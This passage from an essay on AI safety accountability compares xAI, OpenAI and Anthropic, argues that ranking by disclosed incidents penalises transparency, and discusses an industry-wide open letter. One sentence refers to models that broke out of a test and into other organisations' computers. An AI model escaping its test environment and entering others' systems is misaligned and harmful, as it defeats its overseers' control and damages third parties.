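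It is unclear which developer is the weakest. xAI was clearly the worst of the large developers at publishing. Its worst known failures were hateful posts and sexualised images, which hurt real people but are far from loss of control. Models that break out of a test and into other organisations' computers are much closer to the catastrophes that safety researchers worry about. In the summer of 2026, a critic who cared mainly about catastrophic risk might reasonably have named OpenAI or Anthropic as the weakest.

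Ranking the three companies by known incidents, however, would again penalize those that disclose them. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents, and METR was able to investigate at OpenAI. xAI has reported no comparable incident, but it also publishes less about its internal testing, so its clean record is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic can keep most of their standing as critics if they are as blunt about their own employers as they are about xAI. Marks came close when he backed part of a former colleague's warning about the whole industry. Barak's thread would look better now if he had mentioned GPT-4.1.

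### A letter that names nobody

In July 2026 employees of many AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that addressed the whole industry and didn't single out a company as the worst. That avoids several of the problems with Barak's and Marks's posts. Readers can't easily dismiss a letter as an attack on a competitor when the competitor's employees could sign it too. Signing with many others also carries less personal risk for an employee than posting alone, and no signer has to claim that their employer is doing well.

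A letter of this kind suits a problem that all the companies share. If each company is moving too fast because the others are, criticizing the one slowest to publish a safety report would not address the cause, and a company that slowed down alone would mostly fall behind. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that month also made it harder to divide the industry into careful and careless companies.

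A general letter works less well on a problem specific to one company. xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 without a card and published one six days later. A general letter puts no particular pressure on a company in that position, because its managers can agree with it and assume it is about another company. The July 2025 posts made a specific demand of xAI, so Nolan could ask the company whether a card existed, and everyone could see on 20 August that one now did.

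Employees who have signed a general statement about the industry can also better answer a rival that accuses them of singling it out, because the statement covered their own employer too. In this case, the posts naming xAI came a year before the letter, so the critics could not cite it at the time.
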